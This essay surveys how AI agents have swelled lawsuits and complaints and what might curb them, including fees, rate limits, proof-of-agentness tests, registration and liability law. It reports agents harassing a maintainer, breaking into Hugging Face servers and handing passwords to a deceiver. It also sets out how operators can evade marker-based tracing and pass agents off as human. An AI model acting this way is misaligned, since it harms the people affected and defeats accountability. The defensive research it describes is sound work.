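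The 84 cases collected by Schmitz and colleagues do not show how much of the growth is due to AI. The team used a language model to search for surges in 12 countries, checked the results by hand and kept only cases that somebody had publicly blamed on AI. This method will have missed surges that nobody recognised as AI-related and included some that officials blamed on AI by mistake. Сизов writes that most of the 84 were roughly flat until 2022 and rose afterwards. Schmitz and colleagues are more cautious. They have yearly totals for only 25 of the cases, and some of the increases they plotted began before ChatGPT.

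### Lawsuits without a lawyer

American federal courts have the best long-running count. They record whether each side has a lawyer. Shah and Levy used those records to follow civil suits over two decades, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. They also ran commercial AI-detection software on 200 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from each calendar year between 2019 and 2026.

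| Year to September | Suits with a self-represented party | Share of civil suits | Sampled complaints containing AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% | 0.1% (2019–2022 only) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |

In early 2026, the software found AI text in 18% of complaints. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives 29,323 self-represented suits for 2026 as of May. If that count also began in October, the full-year total would be around 44,000 to 50,000.

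Several details point towards AI as a cause. Suits with lawyers on both sides stayed about level, so people were not dropping their lawyers in large numbers. The growth came almost entirely from people bringing suits without a lawyer, while the number defending themselves without one fell slightly. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the early work is putting one's story in the right form. There was hardly any growth in areas such as patents, which demand continuing expertise. In all but six states, the 2025 total exceeded the highest yearly total before AI, which makes a local explanation unlikely.

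Still, everybody gained access to ChatGPT at once, so there is no comparison group of courts without it. Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about the size of any effect. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 6,423 suits per quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152 before, an increase equal to about 35% of the later suits. To estimate how many complaints AI had helped to write, Cohen-Sasson scored them on the uniformity of their sentence lengths, the variety of their vocabulary and their use of words that AI favours. In two large categories of case, excluding complaints on standard court forms, the share with a high score rose by 13.9 percentage points.

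The 13.9 points cover only part of the 35%. AI may have helped many people in ways the detectors would miss, for example by explaining that they had a case or by writing a draft that they then reworded. Something other than AI could also have brought more people to court, and the two figures describe somewhat different sets of suits. The data doesn't show how many plaintiffs used an agent, but people chatting with a model and then filing the result themselves would be enough to explain both figures.

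### Whether AI-assisted claims succeed

If the effort of filing had mainly kept out hopeless claims, new claims should do worse than old ones. Cohen-Sasson compared the complaints that scored high on his measure with others filed after ChatGPT's release. He had outcomes only for cases that had already ended.

| Suits filed after ChatGPT's release | Complaint looks AI-written | Complaint does not |
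|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's first suit in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant had answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 3 of 47 | 28 of 333 |

Complaints that looked AI-written cited more law but failed somewhat more often. Three wins are far too few to tell whether the chance of winning differs. The gap in dismissals is more reliable, but it doesn't show that AI made any particular complaint worse, because people who rely on AI may have weaker cases or less experience. The measure of AI writing also flagged some complaints written before ChatGPT existed, so the complaints that looked AI-written must include some that people wrote unaided.

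First-time plaintiffs made up most of both groups, and a larger share of the AI-written group. This counts against the idea that AI mainly helps a few obsessive litigants sue more often, although "first-time" means only that the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample.

Shah and Levy looked at all self-represented cases that ended within 180 days and found that outcomes changed little. Judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements went from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Because there were many more cases, settlements rose from roughly 390 to more than 900 per quarter, and dismissals from roughly 1,200 to more than 2,500.

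A settlement usually gives the plaintiff something, though a defendant may pay a small sum just to end a weak case. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says it is unclear whether people are getting more access to justice. But the results suggest that the effort of writing a complaint had been poor at separating good cases from bad. If it had kept out mostly bad cases, removing it should have lowered the average quality much more than this.

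Evidence from other institutions is more limited. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attributed most of a 55% increase in cases in 2025 to AI. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants in these courts had become more likely to win. They also describe clear abuse elsewhere, including AI-generated medical certificates in claims for disability benefit in Brazil and organised mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States, but most of the cases they describe involved ordinary people acting in good faith.

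### Effort also kept people from valid claims

The strongest objection to treating these numbers as a problem is that many people never got what the law entitled them to because claiming it was too much trouble. The public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan call that trouble administrative burden. In a paper with Hope Harvey, which Schmitz and colleagues build on, they divide it into three types. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, collecting documents and meeting deadlines. Psychological costs are the stress and humiliation of dealing with officials.

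An agent could reduce all three costs by checking its operator's circumstances against the rules, completing the form and following up for months. The psychological costs resemble the shame that discourages wrongdoing, but the claimants who feel them are doing nothing wrong. Someone too embarrassed to ask for help with the rent may be willing to have an agent do it.

Reducing the effort brings more people forward, and did so before AI. Reports increased by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, and online voter registration has consistently raised the number of people who register. Few would call the extra pothole reports or voter registrations spam. Similarly, Cassandra's pothole complaint for Hannah Fry would have counted as AI-generated correspondence at Greenwich council, though the council presumably wanted to know about the pothole.

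Effort is also an unfair way to choose among claimants. It favours those with free time, education and confidence, and deters poorer and more vulnerable people most. A rich landlord can pay someone to object to a tax bill, but a tenant working two jobs may not get round to disputing a deposit. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), whose author noticed the increase while working for a law firm that represents defendants, acknowledges that AI and templates can help people be heard who otherwise would not be.

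The people who needed help most may not have gained the most so far. Federal courts waive the filing fee for plaintiffs who declare that they can't afford it. Cohen-Sasson found that 42.3% of self-represented plaintiffs had a waiver before ChatGPT and 35.9% after, so the newcomers were on average better off. The number with a waiver still rose, from about 1,760 a quarter to about 2,310, because there were more self-represented plaintiffs overall.

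Success rates can also mislead. Suppose a benefits office gets 1,000 claims a year, 700 of them valid. Agents then help another 1,000 people apply, and 500 of those claims are valid. The share of valid claims falls from 70% to 60%, which managers might see as declining quality, even though 500 more people are now claiming money they were already owed.

### How reasonable requests burden others

Those 500 people benefit only if the office can deal with their claims. Suppose its staff can process 1,200 a year. Before agents, they processed every claim and paid all 700 valid claimants. With 2,000 claims in no particular order, they process 1,200 and pay about 720 people. That is 20 more than before, but 480 people with valid claims are still waiting at the end of the year. Some of them would have been paid promptly if nobody had used an agent. No claimant has behaved badly, and even the 800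 with invalid claims may have believed they qualified.

Federal courts haven't reached that point. Self-represented cases took no longer to resolve than before, but Shah and Levy found that they involved more work. In the 54 court districts with complete data, the average self-represented case generated 23.3 entries in the court's log in its first 180 days by mid-2025, up from 16.9 before AI. An entry might be a motion, a reply or an order. The number of cases also rose, so the total number of such entries per court was 158% above its earlier level. Congress sets the number of federal judges, so courts can't hire more when filings rise.

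The other side has to respond as well. The writer at the defence firm describes longer complaints and more motions that looked increasingly professional but were legally unsound. Bad grammar and missing citations used to help readers spot a hopeless filing quickly. Now a lawyer may have to look up every case a filing cites before answering it, and the client pays for that time even if the judge dismisses the suit. Entries also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers on both sides, probably because lawyers use AI too.

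Institutions under pressure may also start to treat good and bad submissions alike. Some governments dismissed responses to public consultations in batches, including consultations on energy policy in Japan and environmental assessments in Germany. If an official rejects 10,000 similar comments together, a resident who spent a weekend writing one of them is ignored along with everybody who spent a minute. Officials also can no longer treat a well-written comment as evidence that its writer worked hard on it and cared about the issue.

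Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate, with overworked staff and requests for larger budgets but no collapse. They expect the greatest risk where a successful claim is worth a lot of money and complicated paperwork has kept people from claiming, as with tax refunds and court claims. Governments often budget on the assumption that some people who are entitled to a benefit won't claim it. If agents helped all of them to claim, the government would have more forms to read and would also have to raise more money or reduce what each person gets, even if every application were honest and correct.

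## Attempts to make agents' acts costly or traceable again

An office that gets more claims than it can process can ask for more staff, or it can try to restore some of the restraint that agents have removed. In the decision model, that means raising the effort or money an act takes (e), the expected sanction (p × s) or the moral cost (m). Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have proposed ways to raise each of these. Every proposal also burdens some people who do no harm, and a few burden them more than they burden the abusers.

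### Postage paid in computing time

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a kind of postage for email that required no money. The sender's computer would perform a long calculation for each message, and the recipient's computer could quickly check the result. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, while a spammer would run out of processing time. *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) examined whether the scheme could stop spam.

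If each message took ten seconds of computing, one computer could send at most 8,640 a day. The pharmacy spam campaign of 2008 targeted almost 350 million addresses in 26 days, which would have taken about 1,550 computers running day and night. The campaign earned less than $3,000, so nobody would have bought that many computers for it. But the spammers were already using other people's infected computers, whose processing time cost them nothing.

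Laurie and Clayton compared the computing power of spammers who controlled infected machines with that of legitimate senders. An article on CircleID, a site about the internet's infrastructure, summarises their conclusion that any calculation long enough to deter spammers would also stop a significant number of legitimate users from sending mail. According to the article, Dwork agreed that infected machines had made the scheme unusable. The legitimate users affected would presumably include anyone with a slow computer or a large mailing list.

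Laurie (2004) put the finding more cautiously in a mailing-list message (*3. Proof-of-work analysis*). He wrote that the scheme "cannot be a complete solution in itself", and that he and Clayton had tested only its pure form. Other versions require more work from some senders than from others. One requires work only for a first message to a stranger. Another, which CircleID attributes to Camp and Liu, considers a computer's reputation, because a machine that has just started sending mail has at least a 95% chance of sending spam. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, would require work only for messages that a spam filter already suspects. The last two need to recognise likely spammers, and a filter that can do that could block them instead.

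Computational postage would be even less effective against targeted abuse. If each message required ten seconds of computing, an agent could send 200 complaints to a council in 33 minutes while its operator slept.

### Fees, limits and vouching

An infected computer gives a spammer processing time, but not usually money. Charging money for email would therefore be harder to evade than requiring processing time. In the slides for their talk, Laurie and Clayton calculated that one cent per email would come to $91 billion a year. Most of that would have come from people who weren't sending spam, or from the owners of infected computers if they were billed for the spam their machines sent.

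A fee could be more practical for a single institution. In the lenient version of the invented city, agents had reduced the total cost of sending a nasty letter to 5 euros, and 18,000 people sent 50,000 letters. A 5-euro fee would reduce the number of senders only to 16,000, but letters would fall to 32,000 because many people would no longer find a second or third one worth sending. Getting back to the original 400 senders would take a fee of 44 euros, which hardly anyone would pay to report a pothole. Fees are also hardest on the poor. Waivers like those in American federal courts help, but agents can write the waiver applications too, and somebody has to process them.

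*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that websites rate-limit agents, capping how much each one can do in a given period, instead of blocking them all. An agent would state in each request who it is, whom it represents and what it intends to do, much as a browser tells a website its name and version. The proposal depends on agents giving true answers.

The site has to decide what the limit applies to. If it applies to accounts, someone with a hundred accounts can send a hundred times as much. Limits on individual senders would do little about services like iLands, where the burden comes from many agents that each send a few emails. Limits based on human behaviour would also hamper harmless agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to platforms, an agent answering one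 user's question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. A tenants' association that files 300 members' complaints from one account would run into a limit too.

Some open-source projects have instead made a person responsible for each contribution. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to vouch for every change, which restores the effort of understanding it. Nobody has measured how many poor contributions this rule has prevented. The rule also relies on honesty, since an operator who had submitted MJ Rathbun's code under a human name and claimed to understand it might have got it reviewed.

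A project could be stricter and require an established contributor to vouch for each newcomer, with both losing their standing if the newcomer became a nuisance. This would raise the expected penalty for misbehaviour as well as the effort needed to contribute. It would also shut out beginners who don't know anyone on the project, the people Shambaugh had reserved the task for. Still, it would exclude fewer people than tldraw's policy of closing every outside contribution.

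### Challenges for agents to solve

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, to make automated abuse require some human attention. A site that allows agents can't use CAPTCHAs this way, but its owners may still want to exclude simple scripts, which can submit the same form a million times without the expense of running a language model. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a test that agents can pass and scripts can't.

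The website keeps a private collection of story templates. For each visitor, it fills one with random names and facts to produce a passage of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, then displays a question about the passage. The site can calculate the answer directly from the facts it inserted, while the visitor has to work it out from the text.

Eight language models answered 96.5% of 800 questions correctly, while two simple scripts got 21% and 4%. The better script would need about five attempts on average to pass, so the site would have to limit retries or, as Xu and Li suggest, discard questions that are too easy. The site took about a third of a millisecond to prepare a question and check the answer, while the models used an average of 1,647 tokens to answer. At 10 cents per million tokens, a million answers would cost $165, about twice what commercial spammers charged to send a million emails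 in 2008.

The number of tokens needed to pass the test could matter to a spammer, but not to someone with a grudge. The test doesn't check the visitor's intentions, so a malicious operator's agent passes as easily as anyone else's. An operator can also have a model solve one challenge and then let a script do the rest. If one pass covers 100 submissions, each submission takes only about 16 tokens. Testing more often would prevent this, but ordinary agents would also have to use more tokens. Harmless agents that run on weaker models would have the most trouble, since the worst of the eight models failed 15% of the questions.

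Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents without a test, by how they moved around a shopping site. Four statistical methods distinguished people, scripts and agents with an average accuracy of 95.8%. The data came from only twelve people and a few types of script and agent, and a script could learn to imitate an agent's behaviour.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Punishment deters an operator only if somebody can find them. Shambaugh describes the kind of harassment he experienced as "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective".

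The evidence that would identify an operator often exists, but no one party has all of it. A victim sees the agent's messages. The company that hosts the model logs the agent's requests and knows which account made them, but can't easily find the session behind a particular message. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the agents' operator was identified only after the attack was linked to OpenAI's separate investigation.

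*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting this evidence by planting markers in what the agent reads.

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. This body chooses some markers at random, keeps the choice secret and puts them where the agent will read them, for example in a reply to its message.
2. It records when the agent read them, and sends the markers and a narrow span of time around that moment to each participating model company.
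3. The companies search the sessions that were active in that span.
4. A company that finds matches lists the accounts behind them. It can investigate, warn or suspend the operator, or give the information to the authorised body for legal action.

If the operator is careless, the marker can be a made-up reference number such as RMA-7T4Q19. In tests, a simple text search found every code planted in conversations and in test servers' responses. Codes on web pages did not always reach the model, because some agents condense a page before passing it to the model.

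An operator who expects to be traced can destroy the code by having a program reword everything before the model sees it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use markers based on meaning or style, such as an angry tone or a particular page layout. Any one of these appears in many innocent sessions, so the authorised body plants a combination. There are 142,506 ways to choose five properties from a list of 30. The company reports a match if it detects enough of the five.

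| What the agent read | Properties needed for a match | Found when the operator did nothing | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed properties | False matches among unmarked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Sites in a hacking exercise | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

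General rewording did little to help operators evade detection. Rewriting aimed at the planted properties worked well in conversations, which are short and show each property in only a few places. But when Chocron and colleagues planted nine properties instead of five, they still detected 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. The rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers, details that a fraudster's agent would probably need.

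Even a low rate of false matches can flag many innocent conversations. If 100,000 conversations are active in the time span, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces 1,500 innocent matches and at most one guilty one. With nine properties and a threshold of six, the rate falls to 0.2%, or 200 innocent matches, but the search misses 21% of the marked conversations. A second round with new markers would leave fewer than one innocent account on average if the errors in the two rounds were unrelated, but they might not be, because the same customer tends to write in the same way. The tests also used artificial conversations and a hacking exercise with only 150 unmarked sessions for comparison, so the error rates on a real company's logs could be quite different.

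The method depends on model companies, which would have to keep logs linked to accounts, search them on behalf of outsiders, run the software that detects the properties and avoid tipping off the operator. MJ Rathbun switched between several companies' models, so a search for its owner would have needed the right company to take part. The companies would also search the sessions of customers who have done nothing wrong, although they would not show those sessions to the authorised body. An account may lead only to a stolen card. The method cannot trace agents that run on the operator's own model, since no company has a log.

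The agent must also read something that the authorised body can control. A romance fraudster's agent has to read its victims' replies. A harasser's agent could send insults for weeks without reading the replies, though it might still read the victim's public pages, where someone could plant markers. The method will therefore probably work better against fraud and careless operators than against simple, one-way abuse.

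### Who is liable for what an agent does

Once a victim has found the operator, a court has to decide whether the operator is responsible. Agents often do things that neither the developer nor the operator fully anticipated, and Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, asks whether either should have to compensate the people harmed. American victims can already sue under general negligence law. In California, according to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, people are responsible for injuries they cause deliberately or through a lack of ordinary care.

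California bars an AI agent's operator from arguing in defence that the agent acted on its own. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". According to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), the bill became law on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts says it took effect on 1 January 2026.

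The law covers civil lawsuits, not prosecutions, and it does not make operators automatically liable for everything their agents do. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was more at fault. If MJ Rathbun's operator had been sued in California, they could not have blamed the agent's independence, but they could have argued that a personal attack was an unforeseeable result of asking software to fix bugs. That argument would have been much weaker for anything the agent did after its operator heard about the attack and left the agent running.

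Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, explains why the defence would otherwise be tempting. Under the law on people who act for others, someone is less likely to be liable for a representative they don't control. Applied directly to software, that rule would reward operators for not supervising their agents. Kolt prefers a different part of the same law, which makes people liable if they were negligent in choosing or supervising a representative. He would also consider who was best able to prevent the harm and who can afford to pay for it, which could make the developer liable in some cases and the operator in others. He doubts that the law should limit liability to foreseeable harm when agents are so unpredictable.

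*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that applying agency law directly to AI agents is the wrong approach. It instead treats the law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, partly through the interfaces that determine which requests one program can make to another. For example, if the Australian gym's booking system had let people cancel only their own reservations, Andrew Bird's agent could not have removed a stranger from the waiting list, regardless of who was liable for the agent's actions.

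Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for nuisances. A missed gym class isn't worth a lawyer's fee, and unwanted email may do no damage that a court recognises. Pattison and colleagues recount that in 2003 California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had sent mass emails to tens of thousands of its employees, because he had not damaged or impaired its computers. Jeff Sebo would have an even weaker case over the polite emails he received from agents.

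### Agents with nobody to sue

Some agents may have no owner that a court can reach. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 essay by Cowen and Pearson, calls such agents "untethered". A person might release one on purpose, or die and leave it running. The operator might live in a country that ignores foreign courts, or hide behind a shell company with no money. An agent might also start other agents, which start more, until nobody can trace the last of them to the person who started the first. Broughel, in a reply titled *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, thinks the problem is less hypothetical than it sounds.

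Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose giving agents a legal identity tied to an owner through an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Whoever registers the company gets a digital certificate, and the AI has to sign its acts with a matching secret key. This would help people who deal with a registered agent, but it assumes there is a human owner to register.

Cowen and Pearson consider whether the risk of losing money could deter an agent without an owner from misbehaving. They present this as a thought experiment, since agents cannot legally own anything now. It would work only if the agent kept the same identity over time, valued money and had assets that a court could seize. Even then, a penalty would deter only up to the value of those assets. A $10 million fine would deter an agent with $50 no more than a $50 fine would. The agent would also need money before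 it could register, so it would have to earn some while unregistered.

The essay puts more weight on the companies that agents depend on. If providers of computing power refused to serve unregistered agents, operating outside the system would become harder. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in the essay, compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality, which maritime law treats as suspect for that reason alone. But the essay accepts that private hardware, stolen credentials and uncooperative providers would leave gaps, so registration would mostly cover agents that were fairly law-abiding anyway. It would also burden hobbyists and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, as Caller ID burdened women calling from refuges.

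In harassment cases, agents with no owner are probably a rarer problem than agents whose owners are hiding. Someone who wants to hurt a former partner still has to choose the target and keep paying for the agent.

### A dog on a leash

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, has compared running an agent with keeping a dog on a leash. People expect dog owners to control their animals in public, and most owners do so without thinking about the law. If people came to see an unsupervised agent as they see an unleashed dog, operators might feel ashamed of letting one loose. At present, operators face almost no moral pressure to be careful.

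The labelling experiment by Engelmann and colleagues gives this some support, because people cheated less when the dial labelled it as cheating. An operator who thinks of an agent with a public blog as a "social experiment" may feel differently about it once other people call it a dog off its leash. Current defaults encourage the opposite view. According to Cowen and Pearson, OpenClaw's default personality file begins with a statement to the agent that it is not a chatbot but is "becoming someone".

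Leash norms rely on the dog's owner being visible. Strangers can glare at the owner of a badly behaved dog, and neighbours will remember. Nobody could do that to MJ Rathbun's operator, who stayed anonymous even when admitting to having run the agent. Such norms also don't restrain operators who want to do harm.

The objection is strong for malicious operators but less so for careless ones, because conscience doesn't depend entirely on being seen. A norm could also influence the courts, which judge whether someone took ordinary care partly by what other people do. Cowen and Pearson point out that thousands of people have set up OpenClaw agents in much the same way, and ask whether luck alone should decide which of them is liable. If most operators checked what their agents published, an operator who didn't would find it harder to claim to have been careful, though someone would still have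 to trace that operator.

### Defenders with agents of their own

Institutions can respond without senders' cooperation by using AI to read what AI has written, as English councils have begun to do with planning objections. In Unpredictable Patterns, Lundblad warns that this could become a race in which each side keeps buying more computation to answer the other. He suspects that governments may end up running much of their work through agents to defend themselves, without having planned to.

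Lundblad's clearest example is tax. It makes sense for a tax authority to keep spending on AI scrutiny as long as each extra euro brings in more than a euro of tax. A multinational would then need its own agents to answer every query. Eventually both sides might see that further spending gained them nothing and agree, openly or not, to stop. Lundblad calls this "mutually assured depletion", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The tax authority would then find it worthwhile to pursue only smaller companies that couldn't pay for a defence.

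Spam seems to show the opposite. Spammers and filter makers have been trying to outdo each other for decades, and email has remained usable, even for people who have never paid for a filter. This is partly because email providers spread the cost of defence across all their users. They use one person's junk mail to improve the filter for everyone, so small users get almost the same protection as large ones. Screening an email can also cost less than writing one, as it did in the phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues.

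The comparison holds where the recipient is free to ignore a message, which makes harassment a promising case. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* examines the idea that platforms could automatically detect and quarantine likely abuse, which the user could then review or ignore. This would spare someone facing 300 abusive accounts much of the work of blocking them. It wouldn't help with an attack published on someone else's website, like the one on Shambaugh, and a victim who never looks at the quarantined messages might miss a real threat.

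A tax office, a court or a council can't dismiss a claim just because a machine wrote it. It has to decide whether the claim is right, and a mistake can make somebody lose their home. AI can still help by grouping 200 letters that make the same point, so that an officer reads it once. But each new point needs an answer, and senders can use AI to find more of them. Lundblad's race is therefore more plausible in tax and litigation than in email. Sharing the cost of defence would also be harder there, because one company's reply to a tax query is of little use to another. A defending agent also adds a new weakness because it reads text from strangers, who can deceive it, as when Cassandra gave away its passwords to somebody who told it a convincing story.

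### Keeping agents out

Websites can ban agents that are too hard to restrain, and many already try. Bandara and colleagues report that Cloudflare, which carries more than 16% of the world's internet traffic, began in July 2025 to block AI crawlers unless a site's owner allowed them. Crawlers mostly collect text for companies, but some sites also oppose agents that act for individual users. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over agents that shopped there for customers. Pattison and colleagues say that a preliminary injunction in the case suggests such agents may need the platform's permission as well as the user's. In March 2026 a court temporarily allowed the agents on the site.

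Pattison and colleagues, who include Lazar, argue against general bans. They think anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, just as a blind person can use a screen reader. A ban would take help away from people who can't afford a lawyer or an assistant, and it could let a platform force customers to use its own agent. They would require agents to identify themselves and whom they act for, and platforms to disclose how they treat agents. If a service allows anonymous visits, the agent could prove that somebody had authorised it without naming that person. Platforms could still restrict agents, but only as far as needed to prevent a concrete harm.

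Platforms reply that they own their servers and have no duty to help competitors. Agents also add to the load on those servers and don't look at the advertisements that pay for many sites. Pattison and colleagues accept server load, but not lost advertising, as a reason for restrictions, because people can already use ad blockers. They also note that crawlers collecting training data caused far more traffic than users' agents, up to 32 times as much in 2025, and that their principles would not protect those crawlers.

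In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Claude, began editing Wikipedia articles and writing new ones. Reviewers noticed it, the agent said it was an AI, and they banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check edits. They would also let some places, such as support groups, remain for humans only.

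Their case is persuasive for shopping or reading, where one agent does about what its user would have done. It is weaker for complaints, submissions and messages to strangers. Anyone could already object to a planning application, and councils could handle the objections partly because few people made them. An agent that objects to every application in the city does only what its operator was already allowed to do. The principle of proportionate restriction lets an institution act on credible evidence of future harm before it is overwhelmed, but a small council or a volunteer project may not have the staff to gather that evidence.

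Bans also give operators who want access a reason to make their agents pass as people. TomWikiAssist and MJ Rathbun were easy to exclude because they said they were agents. If operators respond to bans by hiding this, the agents that remain will be harder to recognise and trace. A site that gave identified agents limited access, and banned only those that lied about being agents, would give operators some reason to be honest.
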